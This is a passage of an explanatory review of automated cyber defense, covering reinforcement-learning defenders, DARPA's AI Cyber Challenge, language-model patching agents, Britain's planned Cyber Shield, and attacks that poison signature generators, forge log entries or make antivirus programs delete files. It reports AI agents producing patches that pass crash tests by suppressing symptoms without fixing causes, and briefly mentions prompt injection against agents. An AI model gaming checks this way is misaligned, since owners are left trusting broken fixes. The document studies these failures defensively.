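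An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time, as either a focused or a wide-ranging attacker. The focused attacker took the fastest path to the payroll server and ignored machines off that path. The wide-ranging attacker chose targets more randomly and had more techniques. In some runs, simulated office workers exchanged e-mail, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines.

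Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts and could either shut down one machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It had no command for undoing either action. Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated policies over 134 runs:

- No defense.
- A fixed rule that shut down or blocked a machine as soon as an alert pointed to an attack on it.
- A defender trained in a simulator where the alerts were always right.
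- A defender trained in the same simulator with "noise", meaning 1% false alerts and 1% missed attacks.

Five people with experience in log analysis also did the job, always with the simulated workers present. Three faced the focused attacker and two faced the wide-ranging one.

The score was based on ratings of each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability, from 1 to 5. In each step, the defender lost points equal to the sum of the first two ratings for a machine under the attacker's control, the availability rating for a machine the defender had shut down, and half the availability rating for a blocked machine. An office PC had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defender lost 7 points a step if the attacker controlled it and 5 if the defender shut it down. Leaving aside what the attacker could reach from the PC, shutting it down in advance was therefore worthwhile only if the attacker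 had more than a 5/7 (71%) chance of taking it otherwise. For a block that kept the attacker out, the threshold was 36%. For the file server, with ratings of 2, 2 and 4, the penalty was 4 points a step whether the attacker controlled it or the defender shut it down.

The table gives the mean costs with the simulated workers present. "Damage" is the cost of the attack, and "disruption" is the cost of the defender's own actions.

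| Defender | Wide-ranging: damage | Wide-ranging: disruption | Wide-ranging: total | Focused: damage | Focused: disruption | Focused: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| No defense | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
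| Trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

Every automated defender reduced the damage, but most of its total penalty came from its own actions. Shutting down one office PC for the whole two hours added a penalty of about 1,200 points. Against the wide-ranging attacker, people caused slightly less disruption than that, the defender trained with noise caused the equivalent of four or five such shutdowns, and the fixed rule caused the equivalent of eight. Only the defender trained with noise was more efficient overall than the fixed rule, although the paper's abstract describes both trained defenders that way. The other trained defender had a higher total penalty than the rule against both attackers, with or without the simulated workers.

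Against the focused attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and roughly matched the people, because this attacker took few valuable machines. Whether defending was worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight, w, an organization gives to damage compared with disruption. A defender beats doing nothing when

w > disruption ÷ damage prevented

For the defender trained with noise, the paper's results give these thresholds:

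| Attacker | Simulated workers | Calculation | Damage must weigh more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | Absent | 1,541 ÷ (2,904 − 1,673) | 1.25 times as much |
| Focused | Present | 4,157 ÷ (2,883 − 1,655) | 3.4 times as much |
| Wide-ranging | Present | 5,565 ÷ (10,875 − 3,032) | 0.71 times as much |

With the workers present, the defender prevented about as much damage from the focused attacker as it had without them, but disruption nearly tripled. The workers' ordinary activity had roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per step for each sign of attack that the system monitored. The defender had trained with a false-alert rate of only 1%.

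Nyberg and colleagues make the same comparison with a weighting factor, α, but their description of it contradicts their formula, (1 − α) × damage + α × disruption. They describe α = 0 as the point where only availability matters, but the formula ignores disruption at that value. They also estimate that damage would have to weigh roughly 30% more for any automated defender to be worth using against the focused attacker. That estimate is close to the result without workers but much too low when workers are included.

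Five people are too few for a precise comparison. Against the focused attacker, one person scored 2,372, better than doing nothing, while the other two scored 2,999 and 3,497. The two who faced the wide-ranging attacker scored 2,617 and 3,133. The participants' lead over the best trained defender is large enough to take seriously, although that defender's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745. The participants also had only one network to watch and one attack to stop, less than an analyst on a night shift would usually handle.

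The test favored the automated defenders in one respect, because every run contained an attack. On a real network, most two-hour periods contain none, and doing nothing then loses no points. Suppose the defender trained with noise caused about 2,080 points of disruption in a quiet period, half of what it caused against the focused attacker. It saved 2,278 points in a wide-ranging attack, so such attacks would have to be under way almost half the time for it to beat doing nothing. The two-hour limit, however, favored doing nothing, since a real intruder whom nobody stopped would go on doing damage.

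Some problems arose only because the machines were realistic enough to malfunction. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the defender's records listed them as completed. The simulated workers switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. Lore was faulty for a number of runs, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it until they tried a run with no defense and noticed the mistake.

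### Simpler rewards

Most simulators use a reward with many penalties, like the one in CAGE 2. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether defenders learn better from a simpler reward. They trained defenders 25 times for each setting in Yawning Titan, a basic simulator, using networks of 2 to 50 machines.

To compare the results, they counted the compromised machines at the worst moment of each step. A reward calculated at the end of a step leaves out any machine that the attacker takes and the defender cleans within that step. On a real network, the attacker might already have copied that machine's files.

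| Reward in each step | Average number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.7 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.2 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.3 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.3 |

Rewarding the defender for a clean network worked best. A long list of penalties determines how heavily each loss counts, and a defender trained with the wrong weights learns the wrong trade-offs. In CAGE 2, for example, one server counts as much as ten workstations. Penalizing only a total loss worked worst, because a defender that improves suffers total losses less often and so has little left to learn from. All the defenders did worse when the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. Even with the best reward, the average number of compromised machines rose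 to 4.5, from 0.9 when the attacker always moved first.

The results on a corrected version of CAGE 2 are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. One group of defenders earned a reward only for keeping the attacker confined to the office computers. They had 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for defenders trained on the standard reward, and reinstalled computers less often although reinstalling carried no penalty. But in the worst 5% of cases they had 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the factory's server 0.28 times per run against them, compared with 0.03, so the factory's owner might well prefer defenders trained on the standard reward.

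Rewarding a defender for keeping a network clean also requires knowing whether the network is clean. This information is available in a simulator, but organizations usually lack it for their own networks, which makes it hard to continue the training on a live network.

### Unfamiliar networks

A standard trained defender works on only one network because its inputs and outputs correspond to particular computers. Adding a laptop can mean redesigning and retraining it. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes a defender that avoids this by condensing the state of any network into 70 numbers. It chooses among five general actions, such as reinstalling the most compromised computer, and ordinary code then identifies that computer.

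In CAGE 4, standard defenders reduced losses by 58% compared with no defense. A single policy of the new kind, copied to all five parts of the network, reduced them by 69%. It acted 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard defenders. But it had trained on the same five parts, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform on networks it hasn't trained on. It was also far less effective than KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

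Nyberg and colleagues' defenders could also handle networks of different sizes, and had trained on a variety of simulated networks. On the range, removing machines from a list of three made no significant difference to their scores, which depended most on the choice of attacker. Attack programs can also do worse outside the simulator where they trained. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) found that one attack program won 99.1% of the time in the simulator where it had trained but 47.4% in another.

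Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, attribute the gap between simulation and reality to two sources. The first is that simulated networks, users and attackers differ from real ones. The second is that training reduces the problem to observations, actions, rewards and steps. Because of the second, even a perfect copy of a network would not prepare a defender for an attacker who doesn't wait for its turn, or for a command that takes ten minutes to work. They recommend checking simulators against real software, and training defenders against attackers that change their strategy and among users who behave realistically.

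A British defense research program has reported some success outside simulators. Its white paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, lists defenders that beat rules written by human experts, and a defense at machine speed against "a 'real' cyber-attack on a 'real' network". According to Hicks and colleagues, the program had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a more realistic system, but this took a great deal of engineering. Dudman and Bull recommend that their own defender first advise human staff on a test network.

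## Language-model agents that patch and defend, 2023 to 2026

A defender trained by reinforcement learning can only pick actions from the list its designers gave it, whereas a language model can write something new, such as a patch or a firewall rule. The language model has also already learned a good deal about code and networks from text. Researchers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a compiler and a command line, and letting it work on a task over many steps. Most of the evidence on these agents concerns patching, and much of it comes from a second DARPA contest.

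### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. Teams again built cyber reasoning systems and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), could not intervene after deploying them. This time the systems worked on real open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that DARPA also required the finalists to publish their systems.

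Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Over about 143 hours, the organizers gave the systems 53 projects based on software such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The projects contained 63 planted flaws. Experts wrote most of them by hand so that a language model could not reproduce a published fix.

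No rival attacked the programs, and installing a patch caused no downtime. The systems therefore did not have to weigh the chance of an attack against the cost of an interruption, as the 2016 machines had. *SoK* describes how they earned points:

- 1 to 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw and so proves that it exists.
- 3 to 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working.
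- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning concerned a real flaw.
- Up to 7 points for correctly linking the findings about one flaw, with a penalty of up to 7 for linking them wrongly.

For the first three, teams got the higher figure for submitting immediately. The organizers also reduced a team's score on each project according to r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The reduction was 6% when r was 50% and 13% when r was 40%, which matches the formula (1 − r)^4.

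A few wrong patches therefore lowered a team's score very little. Suppose a team had four correct submissions on a project, worth 5 points each. A wrong fifth one would lower r to 80% and reduce the team's 20 points by 0.16%, or 0.03 points, while a correct one would add about 5. Under the threshold C/(C + S), the patch would be worth submitting if it had more than a 0.6% chance of being right, ignoring the penalty for wrong links. A system tuned to these rules would take too many risks on a live network, where a wrong patch can stop a service.

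### Results and costs

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, while *SoK* later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

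The table uses the spending and accuracy figures in *SoK*. The spending covers finding flaws as well as patching them.

| Team | Points | Patches submitted | Correct patches | Spending | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 | $1,600 |
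| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Theori submitted so many wrong patches that it lost 16.3 points even under the mild accuracy rule. The loss moved it from second place to third and reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million.

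DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task but did not define a task. The teams spent a total of $355,500, or about $960 per project per team. That is about six times DARPA's figure, though it may still be cheap compared with an expert's time.

As in 2016, reliability mattered as much as skill. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, whose 47 test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every task from one Java project. *SoK*, which several Team Atlanta members co-wrote, concludes that a system that reliably applied only standard methods would have finished in the top three.

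Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were also largely unusable outside their original teams after the contest, because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

### Patches that pass the test but are wrong

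The usual way to check a patch is to rerun the program on the input that crashed it and see whether it crashes again. An agent can pass this test by suppressing the crash without fixing its cause.

*SoK* compared the contest systems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a minimal patching agent by giving both agents the planted flaws. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%). One rejected patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Another fixed a memory error by removing the line that released the memory, so the program would use more and more of it. The contest's top two systems did better, with error rates of 16% and 21%. Both tested each patch against several attacks, and Team Atlanta's also had a language model judge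 whether the patch addressed the cause.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. One of its examples, from an earlier set of flaws, shows how a patch can miss the cause. In mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, a function call with up to 14 arguments passes them separately, and a longer call packs them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, some calls passed 15 arguments separately. The code that received them treated the first one as a list and read invalid memory. The developers corrected the number. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the first argument was a list. Other functions could still crash in the same way, and if the first argument happened to be a list, the program now used the wrong data without warning.

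Shen and colleagues therefore generated more crashing inputs for each flaw, along with harmless ones. To pass, a patch had to stop all the crashes, give the same output as a correct patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent's patch passed.

| Agent | Original crash | All crashes | Normal behavior | All crashes and normal behavior |
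|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The contest systems did worse than general coding agents, although they also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol (Atlantis used Claude Opus 4.8 as well). Much of what the teams built around the weaker models of 2025 may no longer help.

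Some failures are more harmful than others. On 11.7% of tasks, Codex's patch preserved normal behavior but missed some crashes, which left the program no less safe than before, although its owner may wrongly stop worrying. On 29.1% of tasks, the patch failed the test of normal behavior, so it might break something for legitimate users. Codex's patches were correct on the other 59.2%, so installing them all without review would be worthwhile only if a harmful patch did less than about twice as much harm as a correct one prevented. Many owners would not meet that condition, because attackers never exploit most flaws, whereas a misbehaving program can affect all its users.

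These error rates are probably higher than for typical flaws, because Shen and colleagues picked cases in which the program crashes far from the actual mistake. They also disguised the code, which older tests did not do. On one of those older tests, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes. This suggests that the models had memorized some of the fixes, which is impossible for a newly discovered flaw.

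Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, likewise found that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, when patching six serious and complex flaws, failed to fix the flaw fully in more than half of the cases (Underhill, 2026, *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*). Six flaws is a small sample. The researchers also deliberately varied how accurate and complete their instructions were, so a careful developer might get better results.

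*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to write a patch and another to look for a way around it. On 101 known flaws, the second agent found a new exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. Each successful exploit became a test that the next patch had to pass. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt.

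People write incomplete patches too. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a library for building Java software, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside its destination folder. Their patch checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was named "target", a path into a neighboring folder named "target_EVIL" also passed. The developers did not close this gap until 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 such gaps that developers left in official fixes and later closed. A fair comparison would therefore put human patches through the same tests.

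### Who approves the patches

The main products that write patches still require a developer's approval, so their patches do not count as autonomous responses. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, the agent submitted its patches for human review. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* still says that developers will review, approve and apply them. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a rival product that is meant to cut the time between finding and fixing a flaw from weeks to hours, but it also submits its patches for approval.

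Google's free service OSS-Fuzz, which looks for flaws in open-source projects, now attaches CodeMender's patches to its bug reports for C and C++ programs. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, projects receive the patches unless they opt out. A volunteer maintainer no longer has to write the fix but still has to check it before approving it. Two patches in five may be wrong, and a wrong one often looks convincing because it stops the crash.

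Some vendors also want to remove human approval. Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, which announces a November 2026 webinar, says vendors are offering AI that "ships the fix too" and warns of the risk to live systems. No organization appears to have published results from deploying AI patches without review.

### Agents that defend running machines

Patching a running machine under attack is harder than patching source code, because the defender has minutes rather than hours and has to keep services available. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested agents in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents.

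In each match, two teams received identical machines with the same flaws. Each team had one agent that defended its own machine and another that attacked the opponent's, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrative access, while the attacker started with only a network address. A match lasted 15 minutes. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing "flags", secret files that prove a break-in, and up to 200 for keeping their services available. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each kind of agent:

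| Outcome | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Requiring defenders to keep services running eliminated more than half of their successes. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. Even the strictest measure somewhat overstates their success, because it includes matches in which the attacker failed to find a way in.

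Balassone and colleagues conclude that the attackers had no significant advantage once defenders had to keep services available. But in their matches, only 11 of the 25 teams that patched something (44%) kept their services fully available, compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing (67%). The machines differed from match to match, so the gap could be due to chance. Availability still decided 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner, because both teams had captured the same number of flags. As in DARPA's 2016 final, doing little was a good way to avoid losing points, partly because the attackers were weak.

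People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches did not test complete autonomy. Fifteen minutes was also too short for many attacks, and a real intruder could take days.

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, gave agents more time and a safe place to fail. Their system copies a company's network in an emulator that runs the real software of firewalls, switches and routers. It takes a known attack and looks for a defense in four steps:

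1. One agent suggests a measure, such as a firewall rule.
2. A second agent writes the commands for the devices.
3. A third agent criticizes the commands, and the second revises them.
4. The system replays the attack and checks whether computers can still reach one another and the internet.

The researchers ran 1,782 trials with GPT-5.4 mini on three networks, using attacks such as ransomware and data theft. In 46.7% of the trials, the measure hindered the attack and preserved connectivity. A single agent with the same model and tools achieved this in 10.7%. Most of the gain came from dividing the work among specialized agents, and the rest from the criticism.

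A measure counted as a success if it reduced the attack's progress at all. After the system combined four measures, the attack still completed about half of its steps. The connectivity test consisted of one message between computers and one web request, so it would have missed a rule that blocked only the payroll program. The attacker repeated a fixed script and never looked for a way around the new defense. Given these limits, Frydman and colleagues sensibly leave it to people to install the measures on a live network.

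Newer models would probably do better in both tests. On PatchBench, the same agent software solved 42.3% of tasks with GPT-5 and 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But stronger models would also help attackers, and neither study shows which side would gain more.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

In July 2026, Britain's NCSC announced a plan to use AI agents across government networks and critical infrastructure. Its Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend those systems in real time. The organizations that own the systems would control the agents. Computer Weekly reported that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

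The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of flaws does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the plan's six functions need "significant progress in research". It intends to test the system with defenders in government and critical sectors before expanding it, but has set no timetable. It also invited AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help design the system.

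Pairing the agents makes sense because P2Patch showed that an attacking agent can expose weak patches. But P2Patch attacked copies of programs in isolated containers, and an attacking agent on a hospital's network could disrupt the hospital or attack the wrong target. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got through to real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Under the plan, each network's owner would control its agents, which limits the risk only if the owner can stop them in time.

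### Why officials urge restraint

Two months after announcing Cyber Shield, the NCSC explained why it could not just switch on such a system. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

According to Martin, his argument rests partly on feedback. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. A defender often can't tell whether an action worked. A quiet network may mean that a new firewall rule has worked, that the intruder has found another way in, or that there never was an intruder. An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, whereas a defender experiments on the systems it is trying to protect. Chismon gave the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He concluded that a person has to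 weigh each action and answer for it.

The patching studies support the argument about signals. The agents were excellent at stopping a known crash, which gives a clear signal, and much worse at preserving the rest of the program's behavior. Balassone and colleagues' defenders had similar trouble preserving services. Better tests can supply some of the missing signal, as they did in P2Patch and COHORT.

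The conclusion that a person must weigh every action goes further than the argument requires. Commercial products already take small, low-risk actions without asking. Chismon's own framework allows for this. According to Martin, it rates an action's risk by five criteria:

- Reach, such as one laptop or every server.
- Impact on the systems it affects.
- Criticality of those systems.
- Predictability of the result.
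- Reversibility.

All five criteria describe C, the harm from a mistake, or how well the defender can estimate it. The decision should also depend on S, the damage the action would prevent, and on the chance that the alarm is genuine. An organization that used only these criteria would leave an agent idle during an attack that was about to destroy the same servers.

Chismon advised organizations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts, and to keep improving their security by traditional means. He called safe autonomous action an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), similarly puts reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

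CIR Magazine reported that the NCSC also wants organizations to restrict what their agents can access and to prepare an emergency shutdown. Restricting access limits the damage if an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection). A shutdown prevents further mistakes, but someone still has to find and undo the changes the agent has already made.

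## How attackers turn automatic defenses against their owners, 2000 to 2026

Prompt injection is the latest version of an attack nearly as old as automatic blocking. An automatic defense acts on packets, log entries, files and e-mails, and outsiders write much of that material. Someone who knows how the defense reacts can therefore write input that makes it ban a customer, delete a database or miss a worm. The attacker often needs no password, because the defense already has the necessary access.

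Such attacks make it harder to calculate when a defense should act. The threshold C/(C + S) is useful only with a realistic value of p, the chance that an alarm is genuine, and p usually comes from the record of past alarms. Suppose a product makes 99 correct interventions and one mistaken one in a typical month. If an attacker provokes another 100 mistakes, the product's precision drops from 99% to just under 50%. The attacker also picks the target, so C becomes the harm from the worst mistake the attacker can arrange, rather than from an average one.

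### Forged addresses and log entries

The simplest blocking tools ban the source address of any suspicious packet. The sender can forge that address, so an attacker can make such a tool ban a customer or the name server that a whole company depends on. Banning only after a connection is completed prevents most of this, because the sender then has to receive a reply at the address it gave.

DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban read a server's log of failed logins and banned addresses with too many failures. The log entries came from real connections, but they also contained text that the visitor had typed. Cid (2007), in *Log injection*, showed that if this text imitated one of the server's own messages, the tools would ban whatever address it contained. By default, DenyHosts banned an address after five such entries. It also accepted a word that stood for every address, so a stranger could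 lock everyone else out of the server, including users on the list of addresses never to ban.

Cid, who had written a competing tool, reported that the developers of fail2ban and BlockHosts had fixed the flaw. DenyHosts had no official fix when he published. Ormandy (2007) replied on a mailing list that he had discussed several such attacks the year before and had told the tools' developers to expect more. Cid answered that fail2ban and DenyHosts had closed the earlier hole, which involved the user name, but that his attack used a different kind of log message. The tools had remained vulnerable for another year because their developers fixed one hole at a time.

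### Poisoned training traffic

The signature generators of the mid-2000s gave attackers more opportunity, because the generators learned what to block from traffic that attackers sent. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) tried to make Autograph block ordinary requests for three web pages at their university. Autograph collects messages from probable scanners and turns the most common blocks of data in them into signatures. The researchers had two computers behave like scanners and then send pieces of the ordinary requests.

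Chung and Mok made the task harder by first giving Autograph a list of harmless blocks taken from those same requests. At every workable setting, at least 8 of 10 rounds still produced a signature that would have blocked the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer. The test used recorded traffic, so no other scans competed with the attack, but an attacker could offset such competition by using more computers. Chung and Mok also described, but did not test, similar attacks on several other signature generators, including EarlyBird.

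Comparing each new signature with a sample of normal traffic fails as a remedy if the attacker targets traffic that doesn't exist yet. News sites often put the date in a page's address, for example, so a signature containing next week's date matches nothing in the sample but later blocks next week's news. In a later paper, Chung and Mok presented two more attacks that this comparison cannot stop.

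An attacker can also poison a signature generator so that it misses a worm. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, which they had built. One version of Polygraph blocks a message only if it contains every fragment that all known copies of a worm share. In the attack, the worm's author adds the same 400 meaningless fragments to each copy, and Polygraph includes them all in the signature. The worm then leaves one out, so the signature no longer matches. Once Polygraph has collected a new copy and corrected the signature, the worm leaves out another.

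The researchers simulated a worm that picked addresses at random, with a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses under Polygraph's watch. They assumed that every new signature reached all defenders instantly. By the time one copy of the worm has hit any of the 1,000 watched addresses, each vulnerable machine has had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit too. If no signature works until Polygraph has collected n copies, the infected share is therefore about

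1 − 0.999^n

Against a worm that disguised itself but added no false fragments, Polygraph needed five copies, so only 0.5% of the machines (4,990) became infected. With the 400 false fragments, it needed 400 copies, and 33% of the machines (330,000) became infected. The worm's speed doesn't affect these totals, because a faster worm also reaches the watched addresses sooner. In a simpler variant, each copy carried a random selection of the fragments, so the worm's author didn't have to keep track of the current signature. That variant infected 305,000 machines.

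Another version of Polygraph adds up evidence instead of requiring every fragment. It gives each fragment a score, the share of worm copies that contain it divided by the share of normal messages that do, and multiplies the scores together. Suppose a worm's author finds ten fragments that always appear together in 5% of normal messages, and puts a random three of them in each copy. Each fragment is then in 30% of worm copies and scores 0.30/0.05 = 6. If the worm's essential code appears in one normal message in 10,000, the totals are:

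- Worm copy: 10,000 × 6³ = 2.2 million
- Normal message with all ten fragments: 6¹⁰ = 60 million

The normal message looks 28 times more suspicious than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch even one copy of the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. Collecting more copies doesn't help, because each fragment's score is already accurate. The error comes from multiplying the scores as if the ten fragments appeared independently.

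Better algorithms can reduce the damage. Hamsa, another signature generator, stops adding fragments to a signature once the signature rarely matches normal traffic. In one test of the random variant, it missed 5% of worm copies after learning from 100, compared with 70% for Polygraph. But *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) derives limits on how quickly any pattern-extracting generator can learn when an attacker supplies the samples.

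Spam filters learn in a similar way. Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned one so that it blocked mail its user wanted. One of their two defenses measured how each new message would affect the filter and kept the filter from learning from any that did a lot of harm. This stopped some of the attacks, but it can't measure harm to messages unlike any the user has already received. An attacker could still make the filter block such messages before they arrive, as in the trick with next week's date.

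### Antivirus programs that delete the wrong files

Deleting a file can do more lasting damage than blocking a request, because the file may not be recoverable. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) examined ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and four unnamed commercial products. They tested from the outside which bytes set off each program and found that, on average, 38% of the signatures were simple byte patterns. When they copied these patterns into harmless programs, 68% of the patterns still raised an alarm, with rates ranging from 23% for one commercial product to 95% for ClamAV.

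An outsider can often get such a pattern into a file without access to the computer, because many programs store what strangers send them. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated this with three antivirus products. ClamAV removed a log of failed logins, which destroyed the evidence of password guessing and could also disable tools like fail2ban that depend on the log. A second product quarantined or deleted the recipient's whole mailbox because of a single e-mail. A third blocked a browser's cookie file after a visit to a website, so the user had to log in to other sites again, which gave an attacker a chance to interfere with the login.

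A mail filter at the edge of the network may not help. Only about 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so an e-mail can pass through one vendor's filter and then set off another vendor's antivirus program on the recipient's PC.

Or Yair, a researcher at SafeBreach, a company that sells simulated attacks, made antivirus programs delete the wrong file (SafeBreach, 2022). He planted a file that the programs flag, then changed where its path led before the program deleted it, so the program deleted a different file. The programs were right to flag the planted file, so a perfectly accurate detector would have been just as vulnerable. Yair needed only an ordinary user's account, but the antivirus program had permission to delete almost anything, including files that Windows needs to start.

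In 2023 Bar and Cohen planted malware signatures, the patterns security programs use to recognize malware, in files on servers. Their attacks, described in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (2024), made Microsoft Defender delete web server logs, four kinds of database and its own record of detections. Some of the attacks required no login, because websites store text from visitors in their logs and databases. Kaspersky's program was also vulnerable.

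The table combines the two studies. *Aikido* (Yair, 2022) lists the products that failed the first test, and eSecurity Planet names the five that passed.

| Product | Redirected deletion, 2022 | Planted signatures, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender (two versions) | Vulnerable, for whole folders; fixed | Vulnerable; two partial fixes |
| Trend Micro Apex One | Vulnerable; fixed | Trend Micro's scanner checked only the start of a file |
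| Avast and AVG | Vulnerable; fixed | Scanned only certain file types by default |
| SentinelOne | Vulnerable; no fix listed at publication | Did not use byte signatures |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | Not vulnerable | Did not use byte signatures |
| Bitdefender, Cylance and McAfee | Not vulnerable | No result given |
| Kaspersky | Not tested | Vulnerable; no fix, but improvements planned |

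Redirected deletions were a programming error that vendors could correct within months, but planted signatures proved much harder to fix. Microsoft released a fix in April 2023, which Bar and Cohen found incomplete, and another in December. In January 2024 they reported that Defender would still delete 10 of the 13 kinds of file on their list. The December fix had also created a new hole. It made Defender ignore certain database files, which it identified by superficial features. When Bar and Cohen gave those features to a known piece of malware, Defender ignored that too.

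Microsoft classed the remaining problem as moderate. It said that its approach struck a good balance and that customers could set Defender to take no automatic action. Kaspersky said the behavior was not a security vulnerability. The byte signatures both companies were defending are fast and catch a lot of known malware, but an owner whose database was deleted would probably not consider the balance good.

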